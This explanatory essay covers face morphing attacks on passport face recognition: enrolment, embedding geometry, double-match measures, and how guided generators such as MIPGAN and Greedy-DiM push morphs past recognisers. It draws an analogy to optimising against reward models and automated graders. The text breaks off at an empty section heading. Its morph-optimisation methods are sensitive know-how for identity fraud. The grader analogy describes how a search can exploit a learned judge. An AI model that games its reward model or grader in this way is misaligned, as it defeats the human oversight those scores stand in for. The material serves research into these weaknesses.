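# Optimizing against a learned similarity judge: what face morphing attacks show about reward models and automated graders

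## Passport photographs, face matching and the double-match attack

Face morphing blends the faces of two or more people into a single photograph. Film-makers have long used it to turn one face into another. For identity fraud, a single frame from the middle of that transition is enough, because it shows a face that resembles both people. This image is called a morph. If a passport carries a morph, both people may be able to travel on it, because a border officer or a face recognition system can match either of them to the photograph.

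A face recognition system, or recogniser, replaces an officer's judgement of whether two pictures show the same person with a numerical score. Since 2014, researchers have developed increasingly effective ways to find images that score high when they should score low. AI developers have a related problem, because they train language models and image generators against other models whose scores stand in for human opinion. How much they can learn from morphing research depends on the details of the passport case, starting with how a photograph gets into a passport.

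### From the application to the border gate

In many countries the applicant supplies the photograph. According to *Face Morphing*, a page by the University of Bologna research group that first demonstrated the attack, Britain has accepted uploaded files for passport renewals and New Zealand for visas, while India and most European countries have asked applicants for an image that they can bring as a print. In Germany, 97.3% of enrolment offices were still scanning pictures from a photographer in 2019, according to the proceedings of the *International Conference on Biometrics for Borders* (2020), held by Frontex, the European Union's border agency. Some countries still work from re-scanned prints, according to *Printed and Scanned* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026). A few countries, including Norway and Sweden, take the picture at the passport office, which is called live enrolment.

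When an applicant brings a printed photograph, typically 3.5 by 4.5 centimetres, an officer compares it with the person at the counter. If the two look alike, the authority scans the print and stores the image in the passport's chip. Printing and scanning lose fine detail, and Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, note that this can remove small flaws that would have revealed a morph.

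Years later the holder walks up to an automated border gate. The gate reads the image from the chip, photographs the traveller and compares the two with a face recogniser. It also checks the document optically and electronically for signs of alteration. The stored face is meant to tie each passport to one person. Busch (2020), in *Morph Passports and Border Control*, traces this principle of one individual, one passport to the 2006 rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets passport standards.

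### Embeddings, similarity scores and thresholds

A recogniser consists of a neural network and a rule for comparing its outputs. The network turns a face image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. Most systems scale each embedding to length one, so that the squares of its entries add up to one, and use the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as their similarity score. For embeddings of length one, this cosine is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

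Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the passport photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the holder's live image has (0.8, 0.6). The score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger whose live image has the embedding (−0.8, 0.6) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The gate opens for any score above a threshold set by the operator, here 0.5, so it opens for the holder but not for the stranger.

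Some strangers get through because some people look alike. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the recogniser wrongly accepts at a given threshold. At a rate of 0.1%, if a thousand people each tried a randomly chosen stranger's passport, about one would be accepted. The operator could raise the threshold to stop that person, but this would also turn away more rightful holders, whose scores fall with ageing, injury or a poor picture. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that busy gates with little fraud generally run at settings that keep these false rejections low.

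The false match rate is how often a system wrongly matches ordinary photographs of two strangers. It puts no limit on how often the system will accept an image deliberately made to match.

### How two people come to share a passport

Suppose someone wanted by the police cannot travel under their own name. An accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport and submits a morph of their two faces as the photograph. The officer sees a photograph that looks like the applicant and issues the passport, which the wanted person then takes to the gate. The passport passes every integrity check because it isn't a forgery; the authority issued it to that applicant with that photograph.

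Ferrara and Franco give two conditions for success. The photograph must pass the officer, so it must closely resemble the accomplice and have no suspicious flaws. It must also match both people when the recogniser compares it with their live images. These conditions conflict, because a morph that looks more like the accomplice is more likely to pass the officer but keeps less of the wanted person for the gate to match. The attacker benefits from the fact that people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they have only a small print. Ngan and Grother add that a morph works best when either contributor, if challenged, could plausibly claim that the picture shows them alone. This favours pairs of the same sex and of similar age and race.

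In *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues used a commercial recogniser to compare one morph with several photographs of its two contributors. They used the default threshold of 0.5, which corresponded to a false match rate of 0.1%. The morph scored 0.75, 0.79, 0.87 and 0.94, all far above the threshold. A further score of 0.03 is evidently the comparison between the two people themselves. So the recogniser distinguished the two people clearly but still accepted a single image as both of them, which the geometry of embeddings allows.

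### From early warnings to the 2014 demonstration

*Face Morphing Attacks*, by Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues, traces the idea back to a talk that Matthew Lewis and Philip Statham gave at a biometrics conference in 2004. In 2009 the final draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19792, warned that someone could plant a synthetic record in a reference database, including "feature sets comprising amalgamations of biometric features from 2 or more individuals". It gave morphed facial images as an example, but little research followed over the next five years.

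*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) showed that the attack was feasible. Following the passport scenario, the researchers blended pairs of faces into single images and found that commercial face recognition software matched each image to both people in it. Scherhag and colleagues credit the study as the first thorough investigation of how vulnerable commercial systems were to morphs.

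A demonstration like this proves that the gap exists, which is already a problem for a security system. It cannot show how often an attacker would get past an alert officer and a particular gate, so later work had to measure that. FIDELITY concluded that all European countries should move to live enrolment as soon as possible. Christoph Busch, a biometrics professor who spoke at the Frontex conference five years later, said that very few had started.

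### Known cases, and how little the counts reveal

The earliest reported morph in a passport was a forgery, which an inspector has a chance of spotting by examining the document closely. *Facial Morphing* (2019), by the identity-technology company IDEMIA, recounts that in 2013 German federal police found a British passport with a morphed photograph laid over the original. The paper also reports that at least four European countries had since discovered, always by chance, genuine passports issued with morphs. IDEMIA sells equipment for taking passport photographs, so it had a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the cases are consistent with what officials have said.

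In the best-documented success, a member of the Peng! Collective, an activist art group, obtained an official German passport in 2018 as a protest. Her photograph was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. "Officials didn't mention fraud at any point," she told Vice.

Criminal cases are harder to count. At the Frontex conference, Uwe Seidel of the German Federal Criminal Police Office said he knew of between five and ten real cases at borders. He thought this understated the problem and said there was no central database. According to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization, datasets*, Slovenian police then reported in 2021 that they had seen more than 40 cases, which were part of a paid service that supplied Albanians with Slovenian passports for travel to Canada. Biometric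 Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries, presented in 2024 by iMARS, a European research project on document fraud. About half the agencies had never discovered a morph, and the rest had found between one and five each, mostly by eye. Some had recorded over a hundred cases of other image manipulation.

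These figures do not fit together well. Ten agencies with at most five cases each make at most fifty in total, and the Slovenian police alone had reported nearly that many. Either the survey missed those cases or the agencies were counting different things. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that border inspectors around Europe have found over 1,000 passports with morphs. That number may be correct, but the article gives no source, period or national breakdown, so nobody can check it against the other counts.

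Ngan and Grother say that the prevalence of morphs is unknown and that the detected cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. Even a complete register of discoveries would omit successful morphs, since nobody has a reason to report them. The recorded cases support the claim that people carry out morphing attacks, sometimes as an organised business, but evidence of how well morphs work has to come from laboratories.

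### Measuring the attack and the detectors

Biometrics already had a standard measure for impostors, the share of attack attempts that a system wrongly matches to the target. Busch and colleagues explain that this measure does not suit morphs because everyone who contributed to the image wants to be matched, so an attack that works for only one of them has failed. The double-match rate, also known as the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), is the share of morphs for which both contributors' similarity scores are above the threshold.

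Take four morphs and a threshold of 0.5, with the two contributors' scores as follows.

| Morph | Contributor A | Contributor B | Double match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | no |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.52 | yes |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | no |

Six of the eight comparisons (75%) are accepted as matches, but the double-match rate is 50%. It would drop to 25% if the operator moved the threshold to 0.55, so a double-match rate means little unless it is reported with the threshold or the corresponding false match rate.

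The share of morphs that succeed also depends on how many live images and recognisers they must match. In a test Annalisa Franco described, more than a quarter of the morphs matched every live image on all four recognisers, while 85% matched a single live image on at least one recogniser. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* explains that a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 20059, therefore includes a measure that reports results by the number of live images and the number of recognisers matched.

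Defenders use separate software called a morph detector, which examines the suspect photograph alone or compares it with a second one that they trust. Its miss rate is the share of morphs that it passes as genuine (APCER in the technical literature), and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine photographs that it flags as morphs (BPCER). An agency sets a threshold on the detector's score, and moving that threshold to lower one rate raises the other. Many papers quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. This is useful for ranking detectors, but few passport offices would choose to operate at that threshold.

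The reason is that nearly all applicants are honest. If an office received 10,000 photographs a day, five of them morphs, a detector with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2% would catch four morphs and flag about 200 genuine photographs, so roughly one alarm in fifty would be real. When Seidel asked the Frontex delegates what false alarm rate they could accept at a border, their answers ranged from 0.1% to 10%, and most agreed it should definitely be below 2%.

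### Reward models and automated graders

A reward model predicts human preference. Developers typically build one by showing people pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question, asking which is better, and training the model to score the preferred output higher. They then use the reward model's scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. An automated grader is a model, often a language model, that marks another model's answers, for example against written criteria.

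Reward models and automated graders, like face recognisers, are trained models whose scores stand in for human judgement. Each reduces a complicated object, such as a face or a page of text, to a score that somebody can then try to raise. Good performance on everyday material is weak evidence of good performance on material that a search has produced. This is as true of a reward model that agrees with people on ordinary pairs of answers as it is of a recogniser with a low false match rate. A recogniser's mistakes are easier to check, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not, and a laboratory that made the morph knows which. There is often no such record of an essay's quality, so a grader's mark can be checked only against more human opinions.

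## Why one image can match two people

A gate accepts anyone whose score clears the threshold, so a morph's embedding has to be close enough to two people's embeddings, but it need not be very close to either. Elementary geometry limits how close it can be to both.

### The midpoint of two embeddings

The embeddings of the two contributors are z₁ and z₂, each of length one, and c is the cosine between them. A morph with embedding z has similarity scores z·z₁ and z·z₂, where the dot means the sum of the products of matching entries. The lower score determines whether there is a double match.

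The lower of two numbers is never greater than their average, which here is z·(z₁ + z₂)/2. Among all embeddings of length one, this average is largest for the one that points in the same direction as z₁ + z₂:

z* = (z₁ + z₂) / ‖z₁ + z₂‖

The double bars denote length, and dividing by it gives z* length one. The two scores are equal at z*, and no other embedding has a higher minimum score. Since ‖z₁ + z₂‖² = 2 + 2c, that maximum is √((1 + c)/2). If θ is the angle between the two people's embeddings, the maximum equals cos(θ/2), so z* lies at an angle of θ/2 to each. *Worst-Case Morphs* (Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis, 2021) calls z* the worst-case embedding. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) calls it the optimal morph embedding.

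In the earlier two-number example, a passport photograph at (0.6, 0.8) and a stranger at (−0.8, 0.6) had a similarity score of 0. Their midpoint, scaled to length 1, is about (−0.14, 0.99), and it scores about 0.71 against both. If the cosine between two people were 0.2, each would score about 0.77 against their midpoint. Cosines near zero are ordinary for strangers, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

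These scores are far above an illustrative threshold of 0.4. Real thresholds can be lower. *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems* (Venkatesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used 0.36 for the open-source recogniser ArcFace, at a false match rate of 0.1%. With a threshold of 0.4, the midpoint fails only for two people whose cosine is below −0.68, which would make them nearly opposite. One image can also match more than two people. If k faces are mutually perpendicular, their normalised sum scores 1/√k against each, which is 0.58 for three faces, 0.50 for four and 0.41 for six. The score falls below 0.4 only with a seventh face.

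These figures describe source photographs, while a gate compares the morph with new pictures of the contributors. Kelly and colleagues checked this case with 506 pairs of similar-looking people and three recognisers, setting each threshold to keep the false match rate below 0.1%. The theoretical midpoint matched other photographs of both people for every pair on all three. (The bound holds for cosines only. Some vendors report scores on scales of their own, which is presumably why the commercial scores of 0.75 to 0.94 quoted earlier exceed it.)

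### Objectives that lead to the midpoint

The midpoint between two people's embeddings is a list of numbers, but an attacker needs an image whose embedding lies near it. Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* that the halfway point inside an image generator need not land halfway between the two people in a recogniser's embedding space. Researchers who search for morphs therefore often minimise an explicit objective built from d₁ and d₂, the distances between the morph's embedding and those of its two contributors.

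Colbois and colleagues define the optimum by the sum, d₁ + d₂. Zhang, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *MIPGAN*, use the mean of the two cosine distances, which has the same minimum. (The cosine distance is one minus the cosine.) Kelly and colleagues minimise the larger of the two distances. Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *Greedy-DiM*, adopt a formula from an earlier method called Morph-PIPE, which adds the absolute difference to the sum:

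d₁ + d₂ + |d₁ − d₂|

This is Kelly's objective in another form, although it looks like a compromise between closeness and balance. If d₁ is the larger distance, the last term equals d₁ − d₂, the two d₂ terms cancel, and 2d₁ remains. If d₂ is larger, the result is 2d₂. The formula always gives twice the larger distance, so the two objectives have the same solutions when they use the same distance measure.

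Minimizing the plain sum of cosine distances also gives the midpoint, because the sum equals 2 − z·(z₁ + z₂). Minimizing the sum of angles doesn't single out the midpoint, because on a sphere that sum reaches its minimum, θ, everywhere on the shortest arc between z₁ and z₂, including its ends. An unaltered photograph of the accomplice, at an angle of 0 to one person and θ to the other, would therefore score as well as the perfect morph. The table compares the midpoint of two perpendicular faces with a point on the same arc only 10° from one of them.

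| Objective | Midpoint (45° and 45°) | Lopsided point (10° and 80°) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of angles | 90° | 90° |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Larger cosine distance | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Sum plus absolute difference | 0.59 | 1.65 |

The lopsided point scores 0.98 against one person and 0.17 against the other, so it fails as a double match.

Objectives with the same minimum can produce different results if the search stops before reaching it. For example, similarity scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same sum as 0.6 and 0.6, but at a threshold of 0.4 only the second pair matches both people. Marriott and colleagues minimised a sum of squared distances and found that many of their morphs matched one contributor much more strongly than the other. They measured this with different recognisers from the one that guided the search, so the objective may not be the whole cause.

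### A permissive rule or a misled network

An image can match two people for two reasons, which need different fixes. The first is that the image does resemble both people. The network gives it a moderate similarity score for each, and the acceptance rule counts that as a match. The fault is in the rule, which has to accept moderate similarity because even a document's genuine holder looks somewhat different from a photograph taken years ago. The rule also doesn't require an image to match only one person.

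In the other, the network misjudges an unusual image. Kelly and colleagues trained a second network to produce pictures that look like one contributor, the accomplice, but have embeddings near the midpoint. A person would see only the accomplice in such a picture, so the recogniser's score for the wanted person would no longer reflect any visible resemblance. The paper supports the claim about appearance with example pictures, not a test on observers, but the training explicitly aims for this effect. One part of the objective keeps the pixels close to the accomplice's photograph, and the other pulls the embedding towards the midpoint.

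Retraining the network on such pictures might correct its misjudgements, but it would not make a tolerant matching rule any stricter. Marriott and colleagues argue that a better network could also handle real resemblance, because the face in a morph is a third identity, neither the accomplice nor the impostor, and an accurate enough network would treat it as one. This requires a threshold above cos(θ/2), which is 0.71 for perpendicular faces. Genuine travellers would then have to score above that threshold almost every time, whatever their age, the lighting or the camera.

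### Why more accurate recognisers have not become safer

Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* that more accurate recognisers are more vulnerable to morphs, although morphs should fool better networks less often if those networks come closer to that ideal. The researchers tested four recognisers on two collections of photographs, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The table gives double-match rates for one set of morphs, made by aligning pairs of faces and blending their pixels. The accuracy figures come from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection.

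| Recogniser | Accuracy | Double-match rate, London portraits | Double-match rate, FERET photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.63% | 83.3% | 41.1% |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 59.8% | 34.6% |
| VGG-Face | 98.95% | 39.7% | 22.0% |
| ISV | not given | 59.8% | 44.8% |

The three neural networks fit the conclusion, but three is a small sample, and the top two differ in accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. ISV, an older statistical method used as the "classical" baseline, does not fit. It was as vulnerable as ArcFace on one collection and the most vulnerable of all on the other. For morphs from an image generator with no identity objective, the order of FaceNet and ArcFace reverses (5.9% and 9.8% on the London portraits). An earlier version, *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), drew the same conclusion from FaceNet,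 ArcFace and VGG-Face, without ISV.

NIST has tested many more recognisers. The talk *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) gave two examples. One recogniser wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine comparisons and accepted 24% of morphs for both contributors, while another wrongly rejected 2.4% and accepted 11%. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* summarised the talk as showing that more accurate algorithms tend to be particularly vulnerable to morphs. In May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan showed graphs for five leading developers, including Cognitec and IDEMIA. Their algorithms' false rejections had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

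NIST's trend supports the weaker claim that accuracy has risen without bringing much safety. Part of the reason is almost true by definition, since a recogniser that often fails to match a person to their own photograph will also often fail to match them to a morph that is half that photograph. Suppose a genuine traveller's live image scores 0.5 against their own source photograph, and the difference between the two pictures has nothing to do with the other contributor to the morph. Against the midpoint of two perpendicular faces, the live image scores 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.35, so a threshold of 0.4 rejects the morph. If a better network raises the genuine score to 0.7, the morph's score rises to 0.49 and the morph is accepted.

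The threshold also changes, because evaluators usually fix the false match rate and set each recogniser's threshold to meet it. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, for example, compares algorithms at one false match in 10,000. A network that pushes strangers further apart can meet that target with a lower threshold, so morphs with lower similarity scores can pass. Marriott and colleagues observed this when they compared an algorithm based on a 2017 design with one based on ArcFace, which they call the 2019 algorithm. They made one set of morphs at the halfway point of an image generator and another by minimising distances in the embedding space.

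| | 2017 algorithm | 2019 algorithm, same false match rate | 2019 algorithm, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 550,000 |
| Genuine comparisons rejected | 0.73% | 0.25% | 0.73% |
| Double matches, generator halfway point | 1.99% | 2.96% | 0.07% |
| Double matches, minimised distances | 3.88% | 2.34% | 0% |

The newer algorithm was better than the older one at separating morphs from genuine photographs, but it improved even more at separating strangers from genuine photographs. The threshold therefore fell by more than the morphs' scores did, and the newer algorithm accepted more of the generator's halfway morphs. It accepted fewer of the morphs with minimised distances at the same false match rate, so a more accurate recogniser is not necessarily more vulnerable. Comparing double-match rates at equal rates of genuine rejection,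 as Marriott and colleagues recommend, would show how much of NIST's trend comes from falling thresholds.

### What a stricter threshold costs

The last column of the table is the best evidence that an operator can use a more accurate algorithm to block more morphs. Raising the 2019 algorithm's threshold stopped nearly all of the morphs, but the gate would turn away 73 out of 10,000 genuine travellers instead of 25, which cancels the whole improvement in convenience since the 2017 algorithm.

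The stricter threshold added few false rejections, but several features of the experiment make this result hard to apply to border control. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild rather than from passports, so the figures do not give the rejection rate for people carrying photographs up to ten years old. The team chose each accomplice as the best match among fifty random people, while a real attacker may be able to search more widely or ask a relative. On the other hand, the team scored each morph against the same photographs used to make it, which exaggerates its success. Even the looser setting, at one false match in 100,000, was a hundred times stricter than the 0.1% that Sarkar and colleagues used, which helps explain why so few morphs succeeded even at that setting. Most importantly, the experiment showed only that the stricter threshold stops two kinds of morph made in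 2020. The midpoint shows how much higher morphs from a better search could score.

A recogniser designed to resist morphs can reject many more genuine users. Ngan and colleagues reported one that cut double matches to 4.8%, compared with 39% for a generic algorithm, but it rejected 11.2% of genuine comparisons, while the generic algorithm rejected 1.2%. At a gate with 10,000 honest travellers, that is 1,120 rejections instead of 120.

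However, strict match thresholds now reject far fewer genuine users than they once did. Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, contrasts a legacy algorithm that rejects 28% of genuine comparisons at one false match in a million with current ones that reject under 0.2%. Operators with modern software can therefore use stricter settings, but these figures don't measure how many well-optimised morphs such settings would stop.

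### The twins problem

At the 2026 workshop, Ngan hoped that if developers concentrate on "the twins problem", "the morphing problem may naturally go away". Identical twins pose the same difficulty naturally because their faces are so alike that a photograph of one passes for the other.

Face recognisers do very badly at telling twins apart. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, compared 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins, using thresholds that gave one false match in 10,000 comparisons between strangers of the same sex. Five of the most accurate algorithms falsely matched identical twins more than 99% of the time and same-sex fraternal twins about 80% of the time. Algorithms that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did no better on twins. NIST slides from 2025 still included, among examples of twins and siblings, a false match by an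 IDEMIA algorithm with a score that fewer than one in two million comparisons between strangers would reach.

Ngan's remark rests on twins being closer to each other than a morph is to its contributors. Suppose two twins' embeddings have a cosine of 0.9. To reject one twin carrying the other's passport, a recogniser would need a threshold above 0.9. The midpoint between two strangers with perpendicular embeddings has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of them, so it would match neither. Two people could still share a photograph only if their embeddings had a cosine above 0.62. Present networks cannot practically use such a threshold because, as Hanaoka and colleagues warn, one high enough to separate twins would raise false rejections to "operationally useless levels".

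They suggest looking for features that genes do not determine, such as pores and skin texture, in higher-resolution images than many recognisers now use. Passport photographs may be a poor source of these features, since printing and scanning remove fine detail. Telling twins apart would also not be enough to stop morphing. A network could learn to use skin texture to move twins' embeddings far apart while the threshold stayed at 0.4, but the twins would then have a midpoint like any other two people, and an image near it would match both. Stopping morphs would also require a stricter threshold, so that each genuine traveller had to match their own photograph much more closely. Grother's slides list a plan to report the thresholds at which the false match rate for adult twins becomes viable, which would give operators a first measure of how strict the threshold has to be.

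## How stronger search raises the match rate

The midpoint between two people's embeddings limits how well a single image can match both of them. How close a real morph comes to that limit depends on the method used to make it. The simplest methods combine two photographs by a fixed procedure, without a recogniser. Stronger methods search by producing many candidates, or changing one repeatedly, and using a recogniser's scores to decide what to keep.

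### Blending without a guiding score

A landmark morph blends two photographs directly. Software finds matching points on the two faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, shifts both faces so these points line up, and averages the colours. The result keeps much of the shape and texture of both faces. Venkatesh and colleagues made morphs from photographs of 140 people. ArcFace matched 95.8% of the landmark morphs to both contributors, and a commercial recogniser from Cognitec matched all of them.

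Other methods blend the faces inside an image generator. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real photographs. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. To make a morph, researchers find a code that roughly reproduces each face, average the two codes and generate a picture from the result. This avoids the double edges that landmark morphs often show, but it loses more of the two identities. MorGAN, an early system whose pictures measured only 64 by 64 pixels, produced no double matches in the same tests. Averaging the codes of StyleGAN, which generates much sharper pictures, gave double-match rates of 39% on ArcFace and 64.7% on Cognitec's system. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the generator had learned from photographs unlike the test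 portraits and because its morphs did not follow the contributors' facial structure closely.

Diffusion models, which came later, create a picture by starting from noise and removing some of it at each step. *MorDIFF* (2023) proposed them for morphing because GAN morphs preserved identity much less well than blended photographs. Blasingame and Liu (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks*, used a diffusion model that stores each face as a compact description and a noise image, and can rebuild the photograph from the two. Their method, DiM, blends the two faces' descriptions and noise images in equal parts, then generates the morph from the result. DiM still uses no recogniser, but its morphs did far better than GAN morphs in later tests.

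### Optimising a generator's code

MIPGAN, Zhang and colleagues' method, starts from the average of two StyleGAN codes and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a loss with four terms. Two terms use ArcFace to measure the picture's mean cosine distance to the two contributors and the absolute difference between those distances. The other two are lower when the picture resembles both photographs in fine detail and in structure.

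The team compared 2,500 morphs of each kind on five recognisers, each set to a false match rate of 0.1%. The table gives double-match rates for the more successful of two MIPGAN versions and the more successful of two landmark methods.

| Recogniser | Averaged codes | Optimised codes (MIPGAN) | Landmark blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec (commercial) | 64.7% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Neurotechnology (commercial) | 55.1% | 63.2% | 99.5% |
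| ArcFace | 72.8% | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| VGGFace2 | 64.9% | 79.6% | 87.6% |
| LCNN-29 | 85.1% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Optimising the code raised the match rate on all five recognisers, by between 8 and 30 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from MIPGAN's different method of finding its starting codes. The landmark blend still had a higher match rate on all five, although it didn't use a score for guidance.

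Match rates from different papers are hard to compare. For averaged codes, Zhang and colleagues report the same Cognitec result as Venkatesh and colleagues to two decimal places, so the two teams evidently tested the same pictures. Yet the ArcFace result is 72.8% in one paper and 39% in the other, so the version of ArcFace or its threshold must have differed. Isolating the effect of search requires using the same faces and recognisers throughout a study, and preferably the same generator.

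### The Greedy-DiM comparison

In *Greedy-DiM*, Blasingame and Liu tested several searches on one diffusion model, using pairs of faces from a public benchmark, *SYN-MAD 2022* (Huber, Boutros and colleagues, 2022). The benchmark draws on studio portraits of 102 people and contains the 250 most similar pairs of women and the 250 most similar pairs of men, as ranked by a recogniser called ElasticFace. Blasingame and Liu scored 489 of these 500 pairs, because one of the landmark programs in the comparison failed on the other 11. Each morph had to match a photograph of each contributor other than the one used to make it. The recognisers were ArcFace, ElasticFace and AdaFace, all at a false match rate of 0.1%.

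The unguided method, DiM, makes one picture, an equal blend of the two faces. Morph-PIPE makes 21 complete pictures, with blends ranging from one face to the other, and keeps the one ArcFace rates best. At each generation step, Greedy-DiM-S tries 21 blends, estimates the finished picture each would lead to, and continues with the blend whose estimate ArcFace rates best.

At each step, Greedy-DiM\* can change any part of the model's estimate of the finished picture in whatever direction improves the ArcFace objective, so the result is no longer limited to blends. All three guided methods minimise the sum of the two distances plus their absolute difference.

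| Method | What the search varies | Guiding score | ArcFace | AdaFace | ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark blends, three programs | nothing | none | 87.7–96.9% | 89.8–98.0% | 89.6–98.4% |
| MIPGAN, two versions | the generator's code | ArcFace and picture quality | 72.2–77.5% | 70.6–72.2% | 65.2–66.5% |
| DiM | nothing | none | 90.2% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Morph-PIPE | one blend per picture | ArcFace | 92.8% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
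| Greedy-DiM-S | one blend per step | ArcFace | 93.9% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| Greedy-DiM\* | the whole image at each step | ArcFace | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On ArcFace, the four diffusion methods, ordered from weakest to strongest search, succeeded with 441, 454, 459 and 489 of the 489 morphs. The third method, which chooses a blend at each step, was no real improvement over Morph-PIPE, the second, because it gained five morphs on ArcFace and lost one on each of the other recognisers. It was faster, though, since it ran the diffusion model about a seventh as often. The largest gain, 30 morphs, came when the search could change the whole image.

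Greedy-DiM\* did this without more computation. It made 500 morphs in about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, while Morph-PIPE took nearly seven and a half. Morph-PIPE generates 21 complete pictures for each morph and keeps only one. Greedy-DiM\* uses the recogniser's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective, so each trial improves the next.

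*AdjointDEIS* (Blasingame and Liu, 2024) got a similar result with a different search. It kept the same diffusion model, face pairs and objective, but optimised the starting noise and the compact description by tracing the effect of each through the entire generation. The double-match rate on ArcFace was 98.8%, or 98.0% for a version that adds fresh noise during generation.

The guiding score mattered as much as the freedom to change pixels. When Blasingame and Liu replaced ArcFace with a network that measures general visual similarity, Greedy-DiM\* reached 89.4% on ArcFace, about the same as DiM with no search. When they kept ArcFace but had the search minimise the cosine distance to the midpoint, the rate was only 73.2%. This is surprising because the usual objective also leads to the midpoint and differs only in its scale and its extra term for balance. Either the balance term accounts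 for much of the usual objective's success, or the optimiser worked poorly at the new scale.

One ArcFace model guided the search, and another with the same network design but trained on a different collection of photographs scored the results. AdaFace and ElasticFace also share this design, so the perfect scores cover three closely related recognisers. Longer searches do not necessarily help against unseen judges. When Kelly and colleagues refined their morphs, scores from the known judge were still improving after 200 steps, but scores from unseen judges had stopped improving.

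The benchmark was also fairly easy for the attacker. The live images were studio portraits, without the ageing or poor lighting found in border-gate images. ElasticFace was used to help select the pairs and was also one of the judges. Each person appears in an average of about ten pairs, so the 489 successes are weaker evidence than successes on 489 unrelated pairs. Once every morph matches, the double-match rate cannot show further improvement in the search. A harder test would need stricter thresholds or several live images of each person.

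### Why MIPGAN falls below plain blending

MIPGAN optimises a recogniser's score and still does worse on this benchmark than every method that doesn't use the score. Morphs from its newer version matched both people for 72.2% of pairs on ArcFace, against 96.9% for the best landmark program. The gap varies by recogniser. Huber and colleagues tested the newer version on two recognisers at the same false match rate and got 78% and 83%, against about 99% for the best landmark program. When they relaxed the false match rate to 1%, MIPGAN's figure rose to 95% on both. Many of its morphs therefore fall only slightly short of the stricter threshold.

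The generator is the most likely explanation, because a search can select only from the pictures its generator can make. If the generator cannot reproduce either contributor faithfully, even the best code will give a face some distance from both. The StyleGAN code in MIPGAN has 9,216 numbers, while the picture it produces has more than three million colour values, so the generator can make only a small part of all possible pictures. The noise image in DiM has as many numbers as the picture and can preserve much more of a particular face. A landmark blend starts from the contributors' own pixels, so it loses nothing before blending.

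Two terms in MIPGAN's objective are for picture quality and don't involve the recogniser, so they might also hold down its match rate. When Blasingame and Liu added a similar term to Greedy-DiM\*, the ArcFace rate went from 98.8% to 99.2%, a difference of two morphs. A conflict between quality and identity is therefore a less likely cause, although the term could have a larger effect in a weaker generator. *AdjointDEIS* supports the generator explanation more directly. Like MIPGAN, it optimises codes under an ArcFace objective and uses a generator to produce the image from them, but its generator is a diffusion model, and it reached 98.8%.

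With StyleGAN, guidance helped on all five recognisers, but switching to an unguided diffusion model helped more. Guided methods therefore do not always beat unguided ones. These experiments do not show that MIPGAN found the best picture StyleGAN could make. Its search starts from one averaged code and may have stopped at a mediocre solution nearby.

Greedy-DiM\* partly escapes the limit because it edits the estimated picture directly, so it can produce images that the diffusion model would not produce by itself. Blasingame and Liu noticed a film-like grain in its morphs and suspect that this noise carries information that misleads the recogniser.

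### What the optimality theorems prove

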